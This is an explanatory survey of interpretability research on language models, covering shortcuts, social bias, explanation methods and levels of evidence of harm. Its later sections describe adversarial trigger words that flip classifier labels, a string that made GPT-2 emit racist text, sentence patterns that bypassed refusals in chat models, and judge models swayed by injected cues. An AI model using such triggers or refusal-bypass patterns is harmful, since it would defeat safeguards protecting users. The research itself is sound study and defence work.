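# Explaining black-box language models: security flaws, unwanted biases and the evidence of harm

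## What makes a language model a black box, and why people want it explained

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next, given the text so far. Chatbots, translation services and software that screens job applications run on such models. Engineers set up a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and a training procedure changes the weights until the network predicts a huge collection of text well, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. The resulting model often works, but it is called a black box because people cannot tell from its weights why a particular input led to a particular output.

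The field that tries to explain these models is called interpretability or explainability. Its researchers usually give two reasons for the work. The models may have security flaws that let an outsider make a system act against its owner's wishes, and they may have picked up biases that hurt people once the system is in use. Both reasons are factual claims, and checking them requires some agreement on what an explanation is, what a bias is and what would count as proof of harm.

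### From text to probabilities

Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation as a long series of additions. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, the token's embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". A feed-forward step then transforms each token's list separately. Both steps add their result to what was already there:

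$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l} + \text{FFN}^{l}$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the list for one token after layer $l$. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final token's activations by another learned table. This gives a raw score $z$ for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

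$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If an employer's software uses a model to decide whether to interview someone, the answer also depends on the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

### Too complex to follow, or closed to outsiders

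Anyone who has the weights can write out every one of these sums, but the model can still be a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the term two meanings: a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that a company keeps secret.

Language models are black boxes in the first sense even to the people who build them. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Claude's maker Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, opens with the admission that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Two leading teams have since adopted less ambitious goals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their group at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described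 a similar change at Anthropic, from seeking a full account of a model's mechanisms towards work that might help with safety within about 18 months.

The second sense is about disclosure, where the trend is poor. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what AI developers make public, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Some of the drop may be because the 2025 edition changed its indicators and scored several companies for the first time.

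Disclosure solves only the second problem, secrecy, because a model with public weights can still be too complex to follow. A closed system may be doing a job that a simple model could do as well. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It is no more accurate than three rules about age and past crimes.

### Why people want explanations

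*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) lists four motives for explaining a model. The first is ethics. People want to check that a model's behaviour fits common moral values, and because no exact measure of that exists, someone such as an ethics committee has to judge. The second is safety, which means that the model performs within expectations once it is in use. The third is accountability. When a model has failed, an explanation helps to settle who is responsible, and some laws require one. The fourth is scientific understanding, which includes the routine work of finding out why a model under development goes wrong. Concerns about bias fall mostly under ethics, and concerns about security under safety.

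*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that people want systems to be safe and non-discriminatory as well as accurate, but developers cannot train or test for these goals completely. Nobody can list every test that a semi-autonomous car should pass, or every hidden factor that could make a credit score discriminatory. If a system can explain its reasoning, a person can check whether that reasoning is sound, including in situations that nobody thought to test.

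Doshi-Velez and Kim call this gap incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can measure that uncertainty and work with it, which they can't do for a failure they never thought of. Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that some systems need no explanation, such as software that sorts letters by postal code, because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works.

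The argument for explanation is strongest for failures that nobody has anticipated. For anticipated failures, a simple test is often enough. Madsen and colleagues, for example, accept that fairness metrics can deal with discrimination against groups named in advance. The argument's last step is its least secure, because it assumes that the explanation is true and that a person reading it would notice the flaw. Experiments are needed to establish whether explanation methods do reveal unknown flaws.

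Rudin opposes relying on explanations of black-box models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. She recommends instead using models simple enough for people to read. Her case is strongest for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. For open-ended text, nobody has a short list of rules that could replace the model. Madsen and colleagues add that readable models usually have to be designed anew for each task, which industry rarely does, and that claims that a model is inherently readable need checking too.

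For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners from companies and universities, and 73% reported low satisfaction with current explanation methods. The sample is small, but all the interviewees had at least two years of experience in the field.

### Bias in the learner and bias against people

The word "bias" has a technical meaning in machine learning that has nothing to do with prejudice. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules, so a learner needs some basis for preferring one. That preference is its inductive bias. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, trace the idea to a 1980 paper by Tom Mitchell and put it formally. Training searches a set of possible functions $\Omega$ for the one with the lowest error $L$ on the training data:

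$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f \in \Omega} L(f)$$

The choice of $\Omega$ is an inductive bias, since it rules out some functions before the learner has seen any data. Every learner needs such a bias, because without any restriction, infinitely many functions fit the data perfectly, and most of them only memorise it.

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, for example, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks to turn English statements into questions, such as "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?" Two rules fit every training sentence. One moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary. The rules give different results only on sentences that the researchers held back from training, such as "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". Moving the main verb's auxiliary gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while moving the first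 auxiliary gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

The experiment trained several pre-transformer network designs 100 times each. Two of them, the LSTM and the GRU, are so alike that engineers often treat them as interchangeable. With the same attention mechanism, the typical GRU put the main auxiliary first in 78% of the held-back sentences and the typical LSTM in 5%, so they had learned different rules from the same data. In another design, runs that differed only in their random starting point ranged from 17% to 90% on the same measure. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) also found that training sets with more clauses nested in the middle of sentences pushed models towards the grammatical rule.

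Moving the first auxiliary is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but is not the rule the task calls for. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give an example with pictures. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes moved. A good score on ordinary test data therefore cannot rule out a shortcut, because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same coincidence.

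Social bias, by contrast, is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups of people. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Amazon's experimental hiring program, which marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". The engineers corrected for such terms, but the program still favoured men, and the company abandoned it. The preference came from Amazon's own hiring history, and the program may have been quite accurate at predicting whom Amazon used to hire.

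Writers on explanation often use "unwanted inductive biases" to cover both prejudice and inductive bias in the technical sense, because the two are linked. A model trained on human records picks up whatever regularities help it predict them, including prejudices. Its inductive bias then influences which regularities it relies on and how far it extends them. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly list a hiring model that favoured men alongside an image model that recognised cows by the grass around them.

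Inductive bias and social bias can occur separately. A network that moves the wrong auxiliary verb treats nobody unfairly. Hellström and colleagues point out that a model can also absorb the world's prejudices from perfectly measured and sampled data, without any technical mistake by the learner. The remedies differ too. Changing a network's design may remove a shortcut about corners, but it will not change whom a company hired in the past. So "inductive bias" is best kept for the learner's preference among rules, and "social bias" for the difference in treatment, whatever its source.

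### What counts as an explanation

An explanation method is a procedure for identifying what caused a trained model's output, in terms a person can understand. The resulting explanation can be convincing but false. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. They cite experiments in which unfaithful explanations hid a model's reliance on race or gender and made the model look harmless. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness.

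The most common method is saliency, a score for each input word that estimates how much the word contributed to the output. One version multiplies the gradient by the input. The gradient records how much the output score would change if each number in a word's embedding changed very slightly. For word $i$ with embedding $x_i$, the saliency is

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

Suppose a model rates film reviews, and $f$ is its score for the label "negative". With invented embeddings of only two numbers each, the review "surprisingly dull film" might give:

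| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| surprisingly | (1, 2) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 |
| dull | (2, −1) | (1.0, −0.5) | 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| film | (1, 1) | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |

"Dull" pushed the score up, "surprisingly" pulled it down a little, and "film" hardly mattered. If the model were a linear function, replacing the embedding of "dull" with zeros would lower the score by exactly 2.5. Language models are not linear, so the true effect may be quite different, and a word can matter a great deal even when its gradient is close to zero. A cruder method, which doesn't use gradients, is to delete a word, run the model again and measure how far the probability moves.

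Either way, the scores show which words mattered but not what the model did with them. Rudin gives the example of an image model whose saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same on one photograph of a dog.

A paired test changes one attribute of an input, such as a name, keeps the rest fixed and compares the outputs. Because nothing else has changed, any difference between the outputs must come from that attribute. Hellström and colleagues mention sentiment programs that rated sentences differently depending on the gender of the person in them. However, a test that changes only the name will miss any bias that works through an area code, which can stand in for race.

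Other methods examine the model's internal activations. Some look for a direction, which is a line in the space of activations along which a concept such as gender varies. Researchers can find a gender direction by averaging the activations for texts about women, doing the same for texts about men, and subtracting one average from the other. A new text's position along that line shows how strongly its activations mark it as female. But Lyu and colleagues warn that models encode plenty of information they never use, so finding a gender direction does not show that gender affected a decision. To show that, researchers have to shift the activations along the line and see whether the output changes. A newer technique translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026)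 found that these translations reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context indicates it. Their training procedure did not directly reward faithfulness, so they checked the case studies with independent methods.

The simplest approach is to ask the model for its reasons, or to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. This has become very popular. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) sorted about 2,000 papers and found explanations in ordinary language in nearly half of those from outside language technology. But the model produces its reasons in the same way as any other text, one likely token after another, so the reasons it gives may not be the real cause of its answer. Lindsey expects written reasoning to become less useful for catching problems, since newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

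The methods differ in the access they need, and for a closed model this decides what outsiders can do.

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Saliency from gradients | The model's weights |
| Saliency from deleting words | Outputs, preferably with probabilities |
| Paired test | Outputs only |
| Direction in activations | The model's activations |
| The model's stated reasons | Outputs only |

### Kinds of harm and levels of evidence

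Weidinger and colleagues distinguish harms by what people lose. Allocative harm is the loss of a job, money, care or another good because of how a system treats a group. Representational harm is the demeaning or stereotyped portrayal of a group. They also describe systems that work worse for some groups than for others. This quality-of-service harm includes cases where the system eventually works but requires more effort from some people. Hellström and colleagues give an example from outside language, in which a New Zealand passport system rejected an Asian man's photograph because it classed his eyes as closed. One kind of harm can turn into another, as it would have if the man had missed a flight because he had no passport.

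Evidence of harm comes in four levels. An imaginary program that scores rental applications for landlords can illustrate them.

| Level | What someone has shown | In the rental example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A flaw inside the model | Shifting activations along a gender direction changes an internal estimate of reliability |
| 2 | A flaw in outputs on constructed tests | Researchers write applications, swap the names, and the scores differ |
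| 3 | A flaw in the outputs of a system in use | Scores sent to real landlords differ between comparable men and women |
| 4 | A measured loss to people | Women get fewer flats, or pay more, because of the scores |

The same scale applies to security. An attack may work in a laboratory, then against a product, and only then cause somebody to lose money or private data.

Evidence at one level does not guarantee evidence at the next. An internal difference may never affect the output. Results on constructed tests may not carry over to products, because companies often train their models further on curated text before release. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of biased and toxic outputs, covers models without that extra training, in controlled settings. A biased score may not cause harm, because the landlord may ignore it. Levels 3 and 4 are closest for representational harm, because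 the demeaning text is itself a large part of the injury once someone reads it.

Much of the literature is less strict. Weidinger and colleagues classify stereotyping and unfair discrimination as an "observed" risk, yet most of their examples from language models are constructed tests. In one test, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 completed an analogy about "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. This is good level 2 evidence of a stereotype, but it does not show that anyone lost a job because of it.

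Resnik, in *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024), considers whether harmful bias is "actually a thing" and concedes that a prominent study of prejudice against dialect speakers rested on hypothetical decisions. He replies that other fields act before anyone is injured. If a promising drug shows signs of danger in laboratory studies, its makers may delay, reformulate or drop it. This is a fair argument for caution at level 2, though it leaves open how much harm has occurred. Measuring that harm requires records from systems in use, but the *Transparency Index* lists usage and impact after release among the subjects on which companies disclose least.

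## Shortcuts and trigger words in sentence-comparison models

Some of the best-documented shortcuts in language models come from natural language inference, an academic exercise in which a program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how they relate. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so the label is entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false, so its label is contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so its label is neutral.

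In the 2010s many researchers treated this exercise as a test of general language understanding. One wrote that solving it perfectly "entails human level understanding of language" (quoted in Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*). The work relied mainly on two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. To create SNLI, online workers read photograph captions and wrote one sentence per caption for each of the three labels, which produced about 550,000 pairs. MultiNLI used the same procedure with sentences from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources. By 2018 the best programs labelled 89% of SNLI's test pairs correctly.

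### Answers that the second sentence gives away

That year, several groups of researchers tried leaving out the premise. Nobody can tell whether "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a sentence they haven't seen, so a program that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than one that always gives the most common label, which is right about a third of the time.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only which words and word pairs occurred in them. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%. Poliak and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ten datasets and did better than always choosing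 the most common label on six of them.

These clues, which researchers call annotation artefacts, came from the workers' habits. Workers could easily contradict a caption by negating it or by writing that the people in it were asleep. They could easily write a neutral sentence by adding a purpose or an adjective that the caption didn't mention. For entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The word "cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were neutral. The sentences about dogs in a field come from SNLI's instructions to workers, and "outdoors" and "animal" were two of the strongest signs of entailment.

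Gururangan and colleagues measured how strongly a word points to a label with pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often a word $w$ and a label $c$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, give counts for a portion of SNLI with 133,629 pairs. "Nobody" occurs 592 times in the hypotheses, and 93% of those cases, about 551, are contradictions. That makes $p(w, c) = 551 / 133{,}629 = 0.00412$ and $p(w) = 592 / 133{,}629 = 0.00443$. About a third of all pairs are contradictions, so

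$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{0.00412}{0.00443 \times 0.333} = \log 2.79 = 1.03$$

A word with no connection to the label would score 0. A word that occurred only in contradictions would have the maximum score of log 3, or about 1.10, and "nobody" comes close to that.

A rare word can reach the maximum score by luck, for instance if it occurs five times, all in contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to each word's raw count for each label before calculating the scores. This lowers the rare word's score to 0.03, but that of "nobody" only to 0.78. Even so, "nobody" occurs in fewer than one hypothesis in 200, so the classifier's 67% must come from a large number of such clues.

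These figures describe the data, and a model with access to both sentences could in principle ignore the clues. To test whether models do, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. Three leading models of the time scored 92% to 93% on SNLI's easy pairs and 69% to 73% on its hard pairs. On one of the MultiNLI test sets, they scored 85% to 88% on the easy pairs and 56% to 64% on the hard ones. Some of the gap may arise because pairs without obvious clues are simply more difficult. A model that gets 70% of the hard pairs right must also be using the premise to some extent, so the models seem to have learned some of the task as well as the clues.

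Success without the premise isn't always a sign of a flaw. On one of Poliak and colleagues' datasets, the hypothesis-only program scored 86.6%, beating the best published result of 80.6%. Many hypotheses in that dataset stated that something was sentient, and the program correctly predicted that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Those predictions reflect ordinary knowledge of the world, although the task was meant to test whether a program could compare two sentences.

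*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) compared older and newer models on MultiNLI test pairs with the premises deleted. Google's BERT and two later transformers fell to between 35% and 36%, no better than always giving the most common label, while one older network still scored 45%. These scores suggest that the transformers did not rely on the second sentence alone, but a pair with no premise is unlike anything in the training data. A model might guess blindly there and still rely on a trigger word such as "nobody" when it has both sentences.

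Deleting the giveaway examples from the data doesn't work well. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the word will then mostly appear in the other two classes and become a new clue. Another option is to collect the sentences differently. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), workers wrote hypotheses to fool a trained model, and programs that see only the hypothesis do poorly on the resulting dataset. The pairs are also very hard, and in the last two of the three rounds, the transformer RoBERTa did little better with both sentences than a program did with only the hypothesis.

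Replacing the workers with language models made the artefacts worse. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 86% to 96% of the machine-written test sentences correctly, compared with 72% of the human ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool", which GPT-4 often used to contradict a caption, occurs more than 10,000 times. The machine-written sentences also contained gender stereotypes similar to those in SNLI, such as a link between men and violence, work and physical activity. The models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak left out the filtering that most such projects apply. But researchers now use language models to produce a good deal of training data, and a model trained on it can pick up both the giveaway words and the stereotypes.

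### Word overlap in place of grammar

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that models also relied on rough rules about how the two sentences overlap. They identified three candidate rules and built a test, HANS, from cases where those rules fail.

| Rule | What it assumes | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise implies any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
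| Subsequence | The premise implies any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | The premise implies any grammatically complete part of it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs, which a program generated from templates. The rules give the right answer for the first half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the second. Guessing at random would score 50% on each half, while a model that followed the rules would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. Every model scored at least 93% on the first half. The table shows their scores on the second.

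| Model | Ordinary MultiNLI test | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA, which ignores word order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM, which processes words in sequence | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN, which uses a grammatical tree | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT, a transformer | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The test's difficulty alone does not seem to explain the models' mistakes, which were nearly all in one direction. Online workers averaged 76% on a sample of the test, well below the 92% that people reach on MultiNLI, though three linguists averaged 97%. The workers' mistakes fell about equally on both halves of the test, with 75% correct on one and 77% on the other.

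MultiNLI's training data did little to discourage the lexical overlap shortcut. It contained 2,158 pairs that fit the rule and 261 that broke it. About half of those exceptions had a negation in the premise, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care", so a model could handle them by adding a second shortcut about negation and keeping the first. BERT also seems to have had the grammatical information it needed but not used it. In other experiments it could tell a subject from an object, yet it scored 0% on pairs that swap the two, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

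McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of its original size. BERT's score rose to 100% on all parts of the test. To see whether it had learned grammar or just the templates, they repeated the training without some kinds of sentence. BERT handled swapped subjects and objects perfectly even when it had seen no examples of them. But when the training data included only passives that did not imply the hypothesis, BERT got 0% on those that did, and it also got 0% when the researchers reversed the arrangement. It had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to give every passive the label it had seen on passives before. On another team's test, which used comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

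The researchers made these discoveries without using any explanation method. They guessed which shortcuts a model might learn and wrote sentences to test for them, which works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

### One dataset, a hundred different results

Test results for one trained model may also not hold for the next. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting values of the small final layer that turns BERT's activations into one of the three labels.

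All 100 copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test, between 83.6% and 84.8%, and all of them answered the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs correctly. Their scores varied far more on the HANS pairs where the lexical overlap rule fails, from 5% to 55%. On pairs with swapped subjects and objects, scores ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. Some other failures were consistent across copies, such as those on passive sentences, where no copy scored above 4%.

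As with the networks that learned to form questions, the data and design together did not determine which rule a model learned. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and that small chance differences between training runs determine which setting each run reaches. Later research supports this explanation. Training is like walking downhill over a landscape where height represents error. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), researchers found that the copies that used grammar and those that relied on word overlap lie in separate valleys.

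This complicates explaining or auditing a model, because a finding that one copy relies on word overlap may not hold for another copy with the same design, training data and test score. A company that retrains its model would have to repeat the check.

### More text, different preferences

Language models are usually pretrained on a large amount of general text, then fine-tuned on a particular task. The HANS experiments varied the fine-tuning. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead varied the pretraining, to test whether it changes a model's inductive bias, which is its preference among rules that fit the data equally well.

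Researchers trained RoBERTa from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, three models at each size, and compared these models with the public version, which was trained on roughly 30 billion. Each model then learned to sort sentences into two classes, using examples for which a grammatical rule and a superficial rule gave the same answer. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" (the grammatical rule) and contained the word "the" (the superficial rule), while sentences in the second class had neither. The models were then tested on new sentences that fitted only one of the two rules. The score was a correlation that runs from 1, for a model that always follows the grammatical rule, to −1, for one that always follows the superficial rule. If a model is equally accurate on both classes, the score is twice its accuracy minus one,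 so following the grammatical rule 75% of the time gives 0.5.

Across 20 such tasks, the models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly chose the superficial rule. Only the public RoBERTa regularly preferred the grammatical rule, and even it often chose the superficial one. It was fairly resistant to clues from individual words but much less resistant to clues from capital letters.

The smaller models had the grammatical knowledge. When only one rule fitted the examples, most of them learned it almost perfectly, whether it was grammatical or superficial. Like BERT with subjects and objects, they could represent a feature long before they preferred to use it.

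Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a small share of the training examples with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to that rule when the share rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. Models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on a million words never fully switched. In one task, the public RoBERTa needed only 10 such examples in 10,000.

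The public model was also larger than some of the others and had trained on news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia, so the amount of text may not fully explain its advantage. But the trend also appears among the models that Warstadt and colleagues trained themselves, which is a reason to expect later models, with far more pretraining, to rely on fewer of these shortcuts.

### One added word

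An attacker can also exploit an artefact in the data. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for single words that would make a model answer wrongly when placed in front of any hypothesis. They chose these words using the same gradient that saliency methods use to explain an answer.

They attacked three models that had learned from SNLI. The table gives accuracy on pairs whose correct label is entailment.

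| Added word | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| sad | 1.51% | 0.50% | 0.71% |
| championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |

With "nobody" in front, DA labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. The third model matters most for security because Wallace and colleagues did not use it to choose the words. An attacker could evidently choose words using one model and then use them against another.

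Adding "championship" did just as much damage as adding "nobody", even though it negates nothing. The effects of "nobody" and "never" are weaker evidence of a flaw, since these words can turn a true sentence into a false one and a model that reacts to them may be reading sensibly.

Artefacts in the SNLI dataset explain why the triggers work. Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI's hypotheses by their PMI with each label, and the successful triggers were near the top, with "nobody" first for contradiction. They then tried words with a high PMI as triggers. "No" cut DA's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, "tv" to 1.45% and "naked" to 3.77%. An attacker could have found these words by counting words in the public dataset, without access to the model.

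The attack worked much less well on pairs whose correct label was contradiction, where the five best words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models recognise entailment by the overlap between the two sentences, the shortcut that HANS exposed. No single word can increase the overlap with every premise.

One learned association can be both a bias and a security flaw. A model that associates "nobody" with contradiction will sometimes mislabel an ordinary sentence that contains the word, and an attacker can add the word on purpose to control the answer. Training data in which "nobody" appeared evenly under all three labels would help with both problems. The explanation method and the artefact counts also support each other, because the gradient picked out words that mattered to the model and the counts gave a reason why they mattered.

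Artefacts do not account for every trigger. When Wallace and colleagues attacked programs that answer questions about a paragraph, the words most associated with the right answers made poor triggers. They also found a mostly nonsensical string of six tokens that made OpenAI's early model GPT-2 produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. Nobody has traced that string to a simple pattern in the training text.

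All of this is level 2 evidence. Wallace and colleagues mention only the possibility that an added sentence could get a fake news article past a filter.

### Sentence patterns and subject areas

In everyday use, current chatbots appear to identify correctly who saw whom in a sentence about a doctor and a lawyer. Part of the reason is probably more pretraining, as Warstadt and colleagues' results suggest. Another is that people now mostly give instructions to a general model, whereas researchers in 2019 trained a separate model on each dataset, including its artefacts. Everyday impressions are no substitute for a HANS score, and newer models have their own shortcuts.

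Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied the link between a question's grammatical pattern and its topic. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. If that pattern appeared mainly in geography questions in a model's training data, the model may answer "France" mostly because of the pattern rather than the words. In one example, a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with a similar pattern.

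To test the idea under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of models, on 21,606 statements of fact. Each kind of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author, had its own sentence pattern. They then changed the wording, or used the pattern of one subject for facts from another. The largest version, with 13 billion weights, completed the facts correctly at these rates:

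| Wording | Pattern from the same subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new pattern | 84% | 50% |

The model did as well with antonyms as with synonyms, although antonyms reverse the meaning. Memory for the pair "Paris" and "France" can't fully explain this, because scores for the same kinds of pairs fell by about half when the pattern came from another subject. Making the model bigger did not help, since the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion weights showed similar drops. The results for random words suggest that "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is an unusual case, because the model usually failed to give the expected answer when the wording was that garbled.

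Shaib and colleagues put the link between pattern and subject into the training data themselves, so this experiment shows only that models can learn it. They also tested models as released. On E-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations, changing to an unfamiliar pattern with synonyms in the prompt lowered the accuracy of OLMo-2-7B from 61% to 46%, but that of Meta's much larger Llama-4-Maverick only from 84% to 81%. On a test that asks whether a tweet is positive or negative, OLMo-2-7B fell from 85% to 48%. Llama-4-Maverick stayed at 33% with synonyms and fell from 67% to 22% with antonyms, but these results are hard to interpret because it did so badly even before the pattern changed. Together, the tests support little beyond the conclusion that the larger model is clearly sturdier on the older sentence-comparison task.

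Attackers can use this association, as they can with "nobody". Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but Shaib and colleagues found that certain sentence patterns could bypass refusals in OLMo-2-7B Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4o models. OpenAI's models were already on sale, which brings this close to level 3 for security. However, the researchers wrote the requests themselves, and no one has shown that a real attacker used the method.

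### Models as judges

Developers now often use language models to grade other models' answers. The judge model either scores an answer to a question or picks the better of two answers. As in sentence comparison, the model has to judge how two texts relate, and it uses similar shortcuts.

Two of the most familiar concern position and length. A judge may favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever is longer. A paired test for the first is to swap the two answers and see whether the verdict changes. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, cite several earlier studies in which order and length shifted judges' verdicts. Their own experiments cover length and six other cues. They define an unbiased judge as one whose average score $s$ stays the same when a change $T$ affects only the surface of an input $x$:

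$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)]$$

Researchers collected answers to 4,500 questions and altered them without changing their content. To lengthen an answer, a model added a few explanatory or connecting phrases. Other versions had "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of the answer, or a note that 92% of reviewers had found it helpful. Seven judges, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, scored the answers from 1 to 10. The cues changed the scores, and unflattering cues lowered them more than flattering cues raised them.

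Some of these cues are more irrelevant than others. A person who couldn't tell whether an answer was right might reasonably consider that most reviewers liked it. Length is a clearer example of an irrelevant cue, because a few connecting phrases carry no information about quality, and human raters confirmed that the longer versions were no better or worse.

Xu and colleagues also examined the activations of three of the smaller judges, all open models. For each bias, they found a direction in the activations that separated altered answers from the originals. Shifting the activations along this direction made a judge score an unaltered answer as if it contained the cue, and shifting them the opposite way restored the fair score for an altered answer. Random shifts of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. Xu and colleagues caution that shifting activations along the direction is enough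 to change the scores, but the bias may not normally arise this way.

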